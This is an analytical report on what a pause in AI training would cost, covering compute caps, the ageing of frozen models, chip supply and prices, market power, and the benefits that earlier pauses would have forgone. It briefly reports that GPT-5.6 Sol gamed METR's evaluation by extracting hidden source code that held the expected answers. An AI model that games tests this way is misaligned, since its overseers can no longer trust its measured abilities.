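MIRI's draft treaty does not count the original training run but limits later training to 10^23 FLOP, and Scher and colleagues apply this limit to any further training, even on ordinary web pages. The refresh would use three times that much compute. Within the limit, the developer could train on about 330 billion tokens, of which about 170 billion would be new if half were reserved for old text. In the collection by Li and colleagues, an average month of the web contains about 250 billion tokens after filtering. A model with 500 billion active parameters could train on only about 33 billion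 tokens within the limit, including old text.

That is less restrictive than it sounds, because most web pages add little. A careful selection of new guidelines, statutes, software documentation and news would be much smaller than a month of the web. The draft also limits each run but not the total across successive runs, so a developer might be able to use 10^23 FLOP every year. But splitting a large refresh into three runs in the same month would look like evasion, and the inspectors could refuse to approve it. The developer could also ask for an exemption.

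Scher and colleagues set the limit low because many models' weights are already public. Governments cannot stop people from using those models, but they can stop people from making large changes to them. A trillion tokens of recent text would include new mathematics, code and AI research, and inspectors would find it hard to separate text that updates a model from text that makes it more capable. Regulators could instead allow larger updates if the new version does no better than the old one on a fixed set of tests for dangerous skills. Developers would have to show that the tests were hard to cheat on.

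Under the forms of pause that rule out post-training altogether, users would have only retrieval and other software around the model.

### After one, three and ten years

A rough forecast is possible for uses where someone has measured the rate of change. For medicine, Martínez García and colleagues (2014) found that about one in five recommendations in a set of Spanish guidelines was out of date after three years. If recommendations change at a steady rate, the share that is out of date after t years is

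1 − 0.81^(t/3)

The table applies this to a model that starts with fully up-to-date knowledge. The row for a model with the right document assumes Sol's error rate of 8.4 per cent on changed recommendations. The other rows extend the yearly losses that Luu and colleagues measured.

| Use | 1 year | 3 years | 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice from memory: share out of date | 7% | 19% | 50% |
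| Medical advice with the right document: share wrong because of a revision | 0.6% | 1.6% | 4% |
| Predicting ratings from reviews: points lost | 0.3 | 0.8 | 2.6 |
| Summarising news: points lost | 1.4 | 4 | 14 |
| Telling a politician's party from a tweet: points lost | 8 | 23 | No better than guessing |

The medical estimate with retrieved documents is optimistic because it assumes the search always finds the latest guideline. The estimates for news and tweets may be too pessimistic, since they come from a small, old model and users can now put recent examples in the prompt. Extending a straight line to ten years is also risky because the experiments covered only five to eight.

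After one year without retraining, most people would notice little except that the model lacked recent news, which a search engine would supply. Programmers who use fast-changing libraries would have to give the model documentation more often. Attackers would probably cause the most trouble, especially if companies could not retrain their models to resist them.

After three years, relying only on what a model learned in training would be unwise in medicine, tax or law. A model with good retrieval could still be very useful, but someone would need to check its answers where the rules had recently changed. Coding assistants would write more programs in an outdated style. A modest update to the model would start to be worth much more than it costs.

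After ten years without retraining, a model would probably need more than retrieval to do work at the frontier of any fast-moving field. A model whose training data ended in 2016 would contain nothing about Covid-19 or the transformer. Users could give it papers on either, but it would have to work out from the prompt what every specialist now takes for granted. Its age would have little effect on proofreading, arithmetic, older mathematics or conversation about most of history.

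People would also adapt to the models. If millions of programmers used the same frozen assistant, library maintainers would have good reason to keep old functions working and to write short guides to each change for the model to read. That would slow the ageing of existing models, but it could discourage people from adopting better tools that the assistant had never seen.

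## Supply, price and access during a pause

Once training stopped, use of existing models could rise or fall, depending on how many chips were available to run them and how much companies charged. A pause would immediately free up the chips used for training, but it could also discourage companies from buying new ones and slow the fall in prices.

### What the freed chips could do

The table compares AI companies' spending on compute for research and training with their spending on inference for customers. The figures for 2024 and 2025 are estimates by Epoch AI, some based on press reports. The 2026 figures come from Anthropic's IPO filing, which is analysed in the Tom's Hardware article *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. MiniMax and Z.ai are Chinese developers.

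| Company and period | Research and training | Serving customers | Increase if all of it served customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5.0bn | $1.8bn | 3.8-fold |
| OpenAI, 2025 | About half | About half | 2-fold |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1bn | $2.7bn | 2.5-fold |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | At least $5.9bn | $2.4bn | 3.8-fold |
| MiniMax, January–September 2025 | $142m | $38m | 4.7-fold |
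| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | $183m | $9m | 21-fold |

Anthropic also spent up to $0.6 billion on free users in 2026. Counting free users as customers reduces the possible increase to about threefold. A complete halt to research and training would let the two leading American companies run roughly two to four times as much inference. A law that banned only large training runs would free far fewer chips, because Epoch AI finds that final training runs use a small fraction of research compute. Most of the rest goes to experiments.

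OpenAI quadrupled its computing power in 2024 and again in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). At that rate, doubling its inference would equal six months of ordinary growth, and even quadrupling it would equal only a year. The effect on world supply would be smaller. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the five developers with the most compute used less than half of the world's total at the end of 2025. If they used half, and half of that went to research, a pause would free a quarter of the world's AI compute.

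The chips would also have to suit the work. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, notes that Anthropic describes its compute as a single pool that it can direct to any use, but that the company also warns investors it could end up with infrastructure poorly suited to its needs. Gan assumes that the value of inference to customers rises with the square root of the compute they get. On that assumption, raising customers' share of compute from 45 to 95 per cent increases the value by only 45 per cent. The square root is an assumption, but some diminishing returns are likely because companies already serve the uses that customers will pay most for.

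Customers would probably want the extra capacity, at least at first. Anthropic told investors that demand exceeds its compute, and Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) finds that demand for tokens is growing much faster than supply. Hourly chip rental prices rose by about 30 per cent in early 2026, probably because OpenAI and Anthropic were buying so much compute. Some of that compute was for research, and a pause would end that demand, so other users should be able to rent chips more cheaply.

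### A minimum share for customers

The options from AI Futures Project would reserve 70 per cent of each company's compute for outside customers, or all of it in a full pause. At 70 per cent, Anthropic's paying customers would get about 2.6 times as much compute as in early 2026. OpenAI's would get 1.4 times as much if the company still splits its compute evenly. Companies could use inference to prepare for the next model, so they would also have to agree not to train on customers' data or buy AI-generated data from others, and auditors inside the companies would check that they complied.

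However, requiring a minimum share of chips for customers does not guarantee a minimum number. Suppose a company has 100 chips and uses 27 for customers. It could meet a 70 per cent minimum by giving customers 43 more. If idle chips don't count towards the total, it could instead switch off 62, keep 11 for other work and leave customers with the same 27. In a full pause, it could leave the other 73 idle. A company might prefer to leave chips idle if attracting more customers meant cutting prices for the ones it already had.

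### Chips with a model built in

To produce each token, an ordinary AI chip must fetch the model's weights from memory, which often takes longer than the arithmetic. A chip with the weights built into its circuits avoids this step. The start-up Taalas has made a demonstration chip of this kind, the HC1, which runs Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024. Techzine's *Why etching LLMs into silicon won’t remove the biggest bottleneck* reports that the HC1 produces 16,960 tokens a second for one user, compared with 353 on Nvidia's B200, which has four times as many transistors.

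That 48-fold difference overstates the saving, because a B200 can serve many users at once. In *Physical Foundation Models*, Wright, Wang and colleagues (2026) put the gain at about ten times the speed of ordinary graphics chips, with a tenth of the power. They also explain that a chip with built-in weights still has to store and reread data about the conversation so far, which limits the saving. The largest models have around a trillion parameters, so each would need about 125 chips like the HC1, at 8 billion parameters per chip.

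The main commercial problem today with chips built for a single model is that models change too quickly. A chip takes many months, and often years, to develop and produce, while new versions of the leading models appear about once a year. If a chip takes 18 months to reach customers and its model is out of date after 12, it arrives six months too late. In a five-year pause, the same chip would have three and a half years of use. Eichengreen et al. in Mint expect a pause to make such chips more attractive for this reason. But an 18-month pause would end just as the chip arrived, so investors would have to believe that the pause would last longer.

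Some companies are already investing in chips built around specific models. AMD has bought Taalas, and Google is reportedly working on a chip that builds in parts of Gemini's design. Fixing a model's weights in hardware would make the model harder to update as it ages, although designers could leave a small fraction of the weights changeable.

Techzine mainly objects that a faster chip does not speed up the rest of a task. An agent often has to wait for a web page to load or a database to reply. During a half-second wait, a B200 could have produced about 180 tokens and an HC1 about 8,500, so the faster chip loses far more output. Companies would have to speed up their older software to get the full benefit, which they could do during a pause.

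### Would anyone keep building data centres?

Investors finance much of today's construction because they expect better models to bring in much more revenue. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) notes that the largest developers plan to spend far more on infrastructure than they earn in profit. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic's five largest compute deals would cost an average of $103 billion a year. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* puts the company's revenue at $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, an annual rate of $67 billion. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Zvi Mowshowitz interprets the core of the company's business plan as AI that improves AI, which a pause would stop.

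Supply would not collapse immediately, because companies have already ordered many chips. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* relays a Reuters report that Anthropic expected to spend at least $518 billion on computing over a decade, about 80 per cent of which it could not cancel or would owe even if it did not use the chips. One large exception is a deal with SpaceXAI for up to $3.1 billion a month, which Anthropic can end with 90 days' notice from early 2027.

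Existing models are also profitable to run. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic kept 85 cents of every dollar of revenue after the cost of serving customers, or 66 cents after marketing and partners' fees as well. A company that no longer paid for research could earn a lot from old models and would have reason to buy chips for them. If it still couldn't meet its commitments and went bankrupt, a new owner could run its existing data centres for inference, and the lasting loss would be the data centres that were never built.

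A simple calculation shows how long the freed chips could make up for slower construction. If a share s of compute served customers before the pause, and the stock of chips would grow by a factor G each year without a pause and g with one, there is more inference with the pause for

t = ln(1/s) ÷ ln(G/g)

years. The world's stock of AI compute roughly tripled in 2025, so the table uses G = 3.

| Stock of chips during the pause | If 50% served customers before | If 27% served customers before |
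|---|---|---|
| Doubles each year | 1.7 years | 3.2 years |
| Grows by half each year | 1.0 year | 1.9 years |
| Stays the same | 0.6 years | 1.2 years |

These periods are probably too short. Epoch AI doubts that compute can keep growing so fast for many years unless AI transforms the economy, and orders already placed would keep g high at first. If the stock only doubled each year without a pause and grew by half each year during one, the first column would give 2.4 years. A one-year pause would therefore probably increase the use of existing models. A ten-year pause could easily reduce it, unless cheaper specialised chips made up the difference.

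### The leaders' advantage

Customers would benefit less from the extra chips if companies did not have to compete for their business. Several people raised this objection in NPR's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* (September 2026). David Bellamy, of the UAE-backed Institute of Foundation Models, estimates that its model is about six months behind the best from OpenAI and Anthropic, and he expects whoever has the strongest model when a freeze begins to dominate the market. Nick Frosst, co-founder of the AI company Cohere, says a slowdown arranged privately by the industry would "lock in the advantage" of the few companies with the most compute, capital and distribution. Alvaro Bedoya, a former member of the US Federal Trade Commission, fears that smaller firms would have to sell themselves to the leaders or close.

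Bellamy and Frosst work for competitors of the leading companies, but their argument is plausible. How far it applies depends on the rules of the pause. If a pause forbade only models better than the current frontier, Bellamy's institute could catch up, perhaps within a year. If it stopped all training, or capped training well below the frontier, the gap would last as long as the pause did. If the leaders allowed distillation, rivals could narrow the gap cheaply.

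Models with public weights should also restrain prices, because any company with enough chips can run them. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) found that the best of these had trailed the best closed models by four months since January. Yet customers seem willing to pay a great deal for a small lead or a familiar supplier. China's six leading AI firms, several of which publish their weights, earn about a tenth as much AI revenue as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. Lower prices in China and foreign customers' distrust may partly explain the gap. Anthropic's 85 cents in the dollar suggests that the leaders could cut prices considerably if competition forced them to.

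Eichengreen and his co-authors accept that frontier developers "could become privileged monopolists" during a pause unless regulation stops them from exploiting their position, but they do not specify the rules. Governments could cap prices, or require these developers to license their weights to several operators at a regulated fee. The hardwired pause would make such rules more urgent, because a hospital that bought chips containing one company's model could not switch to another company's model without replacing the chips.

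### The price of a finished task

AI companies usually quote prices per token, but users care about the cost of getting a job done:

cost per finished task = price per token × tokens per attempt ÷ chance of success

A new model can be cheaper to use even if its tokens cost more, because it may need fewer of them and succeed more often. A model priced at $10 per million tokens that uses 50,000 tokens per attempt and succeeds half the time costs $1 per finished task. One priced at $20 that uses 30,000 tokens and succeeds 90 per cent of the time costs 67 cents. Anthropic says that Opus 5.5 cut the cost per task by about 40 per cent compared with Opus 5, through a lower price and greater efficiency.

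*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score fell 5- to 10-fold a year. Epoch AI puts the fall at 9- to 900-fold a year, depending on the level of performance. The cost of running the newest models, however, rose 3- to 18-fold a year because they were larger and reasoned for longer. A pause would also stop that rise, but people who wanted only a fixed level of ability were already paying much less for it each year.

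Gundlach and colleagues attribute about a 3-fold yearly fall in price to better algorithms, after allowing for cheaper hardware. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* puts the hardware effect at about 1.3-fold a year. Together these give a 3.9-fold yearly fall, and the rest of the decline reflects economic forces such as competition. The algorithmic figure is uncertain, with a confidence interval from about 1.5 to 6.8 on one set of science questions, and it is based on a few open models over a short period.

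Much of the algorithmic part probably came from new, smaller models that matched the scores of older, larger ones. A full freeze would stop developers from training more of them. Engineers could still write better software for running the same model, but the estimate does not separate the contribution of such software. Under a compute cap, developers could still train small models, so routine tasks might keep getting cheaper while tasks that need the best existing model did not.

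If hardware improved but algorithms did not, a task that costs $1 today would cost 46 cents after three years. If algorithms also kept improving at the past rate, it would cost less than 2 cents. The difference would matter little to the clinics in Nairobi, whose model already costs four cents per patient, but much more to people who need many long attempts from the best models. Astra's later solutions to Bloom's conjectures cost about $67,000 each, including failed attempts. After three years, the same work would cost about $30,000 with better hardware alone, and about $1,100 if algorithms had improved as well.

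## What earlier pauses would have cost

Estimates of the benefits a future pause would delay or prevent, such as those for prices, assume that past trends would otherwise continue. Estimates for an earlier pause don't need that assumption, because people have since used the models the pause would have prevented. This section considers pauses starting on two dates. The first is March 2023, when *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (Future of Life Institute, 2023) asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. This open letter has almost 32,000 signatures. The second is August 2025, just after OpenAI released GPT-5.

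The method sorts the benefits people have received since each date by whether they needed a general model trained after that date. Nobody knows what people would have built instead. Engineers might have made much better scaffolds for GPT-4, or investors might have lost interest in AI. The count also stops in late 2026, so it leaves out any medicines that newer models have helped discover but patients will not receive until the 2030s.

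### How far the models have come

Three measures show roughly how much capability each pause would have forgone. The first is Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, scaled so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. The second is METR's time horizon, the length of tasks (in human working time) that a model can complete, here with 50 per cent reliability. The third is the score on FrontierMath Tier 4 problems.

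| Measure | GPT-4, March 2023 | GPT-5, August 2025 | Best model by September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's index | 125.8 | 150 | 167 (GPT-6 Astra) |
| METR's time horizon | 3.5 minutes | 214 minutes | At least 16 hours (Claude Mythos Preview) |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Did not yet exist | About 5% (best score in July 2025) | 97.6% (GPT-6 Astra) |

The index varies slightly between editions, and Epoch AI also gives GPT-4 a score of 126.2. The time horizons are much less certain. METR (2026) puts GPT-5's time horizon between about two and eight hours, and raised its central estimate by 55 per cent after changing the set of tasks. METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 longest tasks and estimated the times for the rest. The 16 hours for Mythos Preview is a lower bound that Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself*, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*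 warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

Cheating makes the newest models even harder to measure. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, the model sometimes exploited faults in the test, for example by extracting hidden source code that gave the expected answer. Its time horizon depended heavily on how METR counted these attempts.

The mathematics scores come from different sets of problems. The 5 per cent, reported by the Chinese outlet QbitAI, was the best score on the original 50 problems. ASCII.jp's *OpenAI「GPT-6 Astra」驚異の進化 “未知に挑む力”人間超える* gives Astra's score on the 43 problems left after Epoch AI corrected the set in June 2026.

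None of these numbers measures how much more useful the models became. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, explains that one point on a benchmark can represent different amounts of extra ability, unlike one degree Celsius, which is always the same amount of extra heat.

### Stopping at GPT-4

The Future of Life Institute asked developers to make their existing systems more accurate and reliable, not to halt all AI development. It promised an "AI summer" in which society would reap the rewards and have time to adapt. The idea that existing models could supply plenty of benefits is therefore at least as old as GPT-4.

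Users would have lost little at first from a six-month pause. GPT-4 led Epoch AI's index for about a year, until Claude 3 Opus narrowly overtook it in February 2024. Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*, a summary of a 2023 debate, reports that the organisers could not find anyone to defend a six-month pause. Most people thought companies needed more than six months to prepare their next big training run anyway.

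The loss could have grown later. If every model after GPT-4 had arrived six months late, the best public model in September 2026 would have been GPT-5.4 Pro, which scores about 159 on the index, instead of Astra, which scores 167. The delay would probably have been shorter than that, because chips would have kept improving during the pause and developers could have used them to catch up. Critics in the 2023 debate expected developers to catch up this way and thought the sudden jump would be dangerous.

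The benefits lost to a lasting stop would have depended on how the rules defined GPT-4's level. PauseAI proposes forbidding general models that have more than a trillion parameters, take more than 10^25 FLOP to train, or are likely to be more capable than GPT-4. The limits on size and compute would have allowed DeepSeek-V3.2, a Chinese model released in December 2025, which has 671 billion parameters and took 4.2 × 10^24 FLOP to train, by Epoch AI's estimate. Only the capability rule would have forbidden it, because Epoch AI gives it 146.6 on the index, most of the way from GPT-4 to GPT-5.

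DeepSeek might not have got that far during a pause, since it could no longer have learned from companies training larger models. Still, judging by its model, a cap on compute at GPT-4's level could have given up far fewer of AI's benefits than a freeze on capability at that level.

### Stopping after GPT-5

A stop in August 2025 would have prevented much more progress in its first year than one in March 2023. The best score on the index rose by less than 3 points in the 14 months after GPT-4, but by 17 points in the 13 months after GPT-5. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates the acceleration to April 2024, when growth nearly doubled. Epoch AI notes that this roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models and a greater focus on reinforcement learning.

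Users would also have noticed the later pause sooner. The top model on the index has changed 17 times since February 2024, and the median leader has held the position for about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*.

Progress inside the companies may be speeding up further. METR studied Anthropic's internal models and concluded that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR thinks AI's own contribution to research probably explains most of the acceleration. If so, a pause of a given length will forgo more capability the later it begins.

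### Which benefits needed newer models

The table sorts some of the benefits from earlier sections. The entries are judgements, because nobody has rerun the studies with the older models.

| Benefit | Stop at GPT-4 | Stop after GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Protein structures, weather forecasts, breast screening | Unaffected | Unaffected |
| Customer support | Mostly available | Available |
| Translation and business writing | Partly available | Mostly available |
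| Checking clinical notes | Partly available, at a higher price | Available |
| Long coding tasks | Mostly lost | Partly available |
| Research mathematics | Mostly lost | Mostly lost |

Neither pause would have affected narrow AI for science and imaging. AlphaFold 2 and the Swedish breast-screening trial came before GPT-4. The large biology models ESM3 and Evo 2 came later, but each was trained with less compute than PauseAI's limit allows.

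People could have gained much of AI's benefit in writing and customer support by using an old model better. The call-centre assistant that greatly helped novices used a model from before ChatGPT. Some people preferred older models for conversation and writing. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, so many users complained that the company brought GPT-4o back for subscribers within days.

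The Kenyan clinics show that cost can matter as much as ability. Their tool used GPT-4o, which scores only about 3 points higher than GPT-4 on Epoch AI's index, so GPT-4 could probably have found many of the same mistakes. But at OpenAI's launch price, GPT-4 cost 6 to 12 times as much per token as GPT-4o did by late 2024. That would have raised the tool's cost per patient from four cents to about 24 to 48 cents, more than the 15 cents it saved on antibiotics. OpenAI might have cut GPT-4's price during a pause, but GPT-4 was also slower, and the clinics needed answers within three seconds.

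Long coding tasks depended much more on newer models. A pause at GPT-4 would have left programmers with autocomplete, which accounts for about a third of the increase in software releases on GitHub. After a pause at GPT-5, they would also have had agents such as Claude Code, but they would have missed the second jump in output that followed Opus 4.5 in November 2025.

Research mathematics would have lost the most, including nearly all of OpenAI's hundreds of proofs, but it would still have had some results. In 2023, Google DeepMind's FunSearch improved on known solutions to a problem in combinatorics using a model built on PaLM 2. The largest version of PaLM 2 scores 11 points below GPT-4 on the index.

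### What customers pay

Revenue is a rough sign of what users value, because few customers keep paying for something they don't find useful. Sherwood News reports that OpenAI's annualised revenue rose from $6 billion in 2024 to over $20 billion in 2025. In September 2026 Axios put it near $70 billion, citing unnamed sources. If newer models caused all the growth since 2025, a pause after GPT-5 would have left OpenAI's customers without at least $50 billion a year in AI services they were willing to buy.

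Revenue growth would be a poor estimate of the loss. Some of it came from people and firms who had only just started using AI and might have bought GPT-5 if nothing better had existed. Even when work moved to a newer model, revenue reflects the full price of that model, not how much it improved on the old one. Suppose a law firm pays $3,000 a month for the newest model and gets work worth $5,000 from it. If the old model would have produced work worth $4,500 at the same price, the new one adds only $500 of value, but the developer records $3,000 in revenue.

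Some uses also benefit one customer at another's expense. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) predicts that the first trillion dollars of AI revenue will be concentrated in high-return fields instead of spread across the economy, and it lists quantitative trading and cybersecurity among the valuable fields. A fund that uses AI to trade better gains largely from other traders. If a bank and the criminals targeting it both buy AI, the bank may be no safer than before.

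Spending can also grow faster than results. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the median researcher used $2,400 worth of coding agents a day in October, at list prices, 62 per cent more than in September. The agents' success rate on research tasks that take a person two to four hours took seven months to double, from 23 to 46 per cent.

On the other hand, revenue leaves out the value to people who use AI for free and what paying customers gain beyond the price. These gains could be large, but we can't tell from revenue how much of them required a newer model, which is what matters for a pause.

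OpenAI also asked its researchers what they would give up to keep frontier coding agents for three months. The median answer was 30 per cent of their team's computing power or, in a separate question, 40 per cent of its staff. This is more direct evidence of the agents' value than spending is, but the trade was hypothetical, and few people use AI as heavily as OpenAI's researchers. Even during a pause, they would have had older agents.

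### Could anyone have listed the losses in 2023?

People in 2023 could not have written a good list of what would be lost in a lasting pause. Many of the tests now used to measure what would have been lost did not exist yet. To measure GPT-5's advance over GPT-4, Epoch AI had to rely partly on newer benchmarks than those used to compare GPT-4 with GPT-3.

Forecasters have also badly underestimated progress on existing tests. In 2021 the Berkeley statistician Jacob Steinhardt arranged for professional forecasters to predict the best score an AI model would get a year later on a set of competition mathematics problems. They expected about 13 per cent, and the actual score was 50 per cent. Current lists of what requires a more capable model are therefore probably too short as well.

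In 2023, people could see the general direction of AI progress, but not which tasks models would learn or when. Programmers already used autocomplete, and the open letter included the question of whether people should let machines "automate away all the jobs".

People today can at least name many things that current models do badly. The best model scores 12 per cent on the test by Kan and colleagues, which covers 11 fields from chip design to law. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update included tasks requiring judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful, and the models were also worse than people at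 scoring philosophical arguments. But a list of these weaknesses would include only those that someone thought to test, so it would still leave out uses that nobody has imagined.

A list of the abilities an earlier pause would have prevented can also be too long, because an old model can sometimes do more than people think. Step-by-step reasoning, for example, might have seemed to require the next generation of models until researchers found that a prompt could produce it in existing ones. And an unexpected ability may have little practical benefit, as when Astra learned to play puzzle games without instructions, which improved few people's lives.

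### Benchmarks and real work

Measured gains in output and health since 2023 have been much smaller than the rise in benchmark scores. Software releases rose far less than the amount of code, and the Kenyan trial could not confirm that patients did better.

Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, attributes part of the gap to the choice of tests. A computer has to be able to mark a benchmark's answers, so benchmarks tend to use tidy tasks rather than the messy ones that make up most jobs. METR acknowledges that its tasks are cleaner than most paid work, and that agents do substantially worse when people judge the whole result than when an automatic test does.

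OpenAI reports that in October 2026 its agents succeeded at 46 per cent of two-to-four-hour research tasks and 35 per cent of four-to-eight-hour ones. Fitting the kind of curve METR uses gives a time horizon of a little over two hours, compared with at least 16 hours for Mythos Preview on METR's tasks. The comparison is rough, because OpenAI's researchers know their projects well and would finish a given task faster than the newcomers METR hires.

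The trend is less favourable to a pause. The same calculation for March, when the success rates were 23 and 13 per cent, gives a horizon of about 50 minutes, which implies that the horizon doubles every five months, not much more slowly than on METR's benchmark. Naam finds much slower growth than forecasts predicted when he requires 80 per cent success and looks only at June to October. Both estimates are fragile because they rest on so few months of data. But if the longer trend is right, benchmarks overstate AI's ability to do real work much more than its rate of improvement, and a pause starting in March 2026 would have forgone a real improvement within seven months.

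Another reason the gains so far are small is that firms have had little time to reorganise and new medicines have had little time to go through trials. Repeating the same two tests in 2035 would probably show larger losses from both pauses. The comparison would also need to include everything people might have learned to do with GPT-4 or GPT-5 by then.
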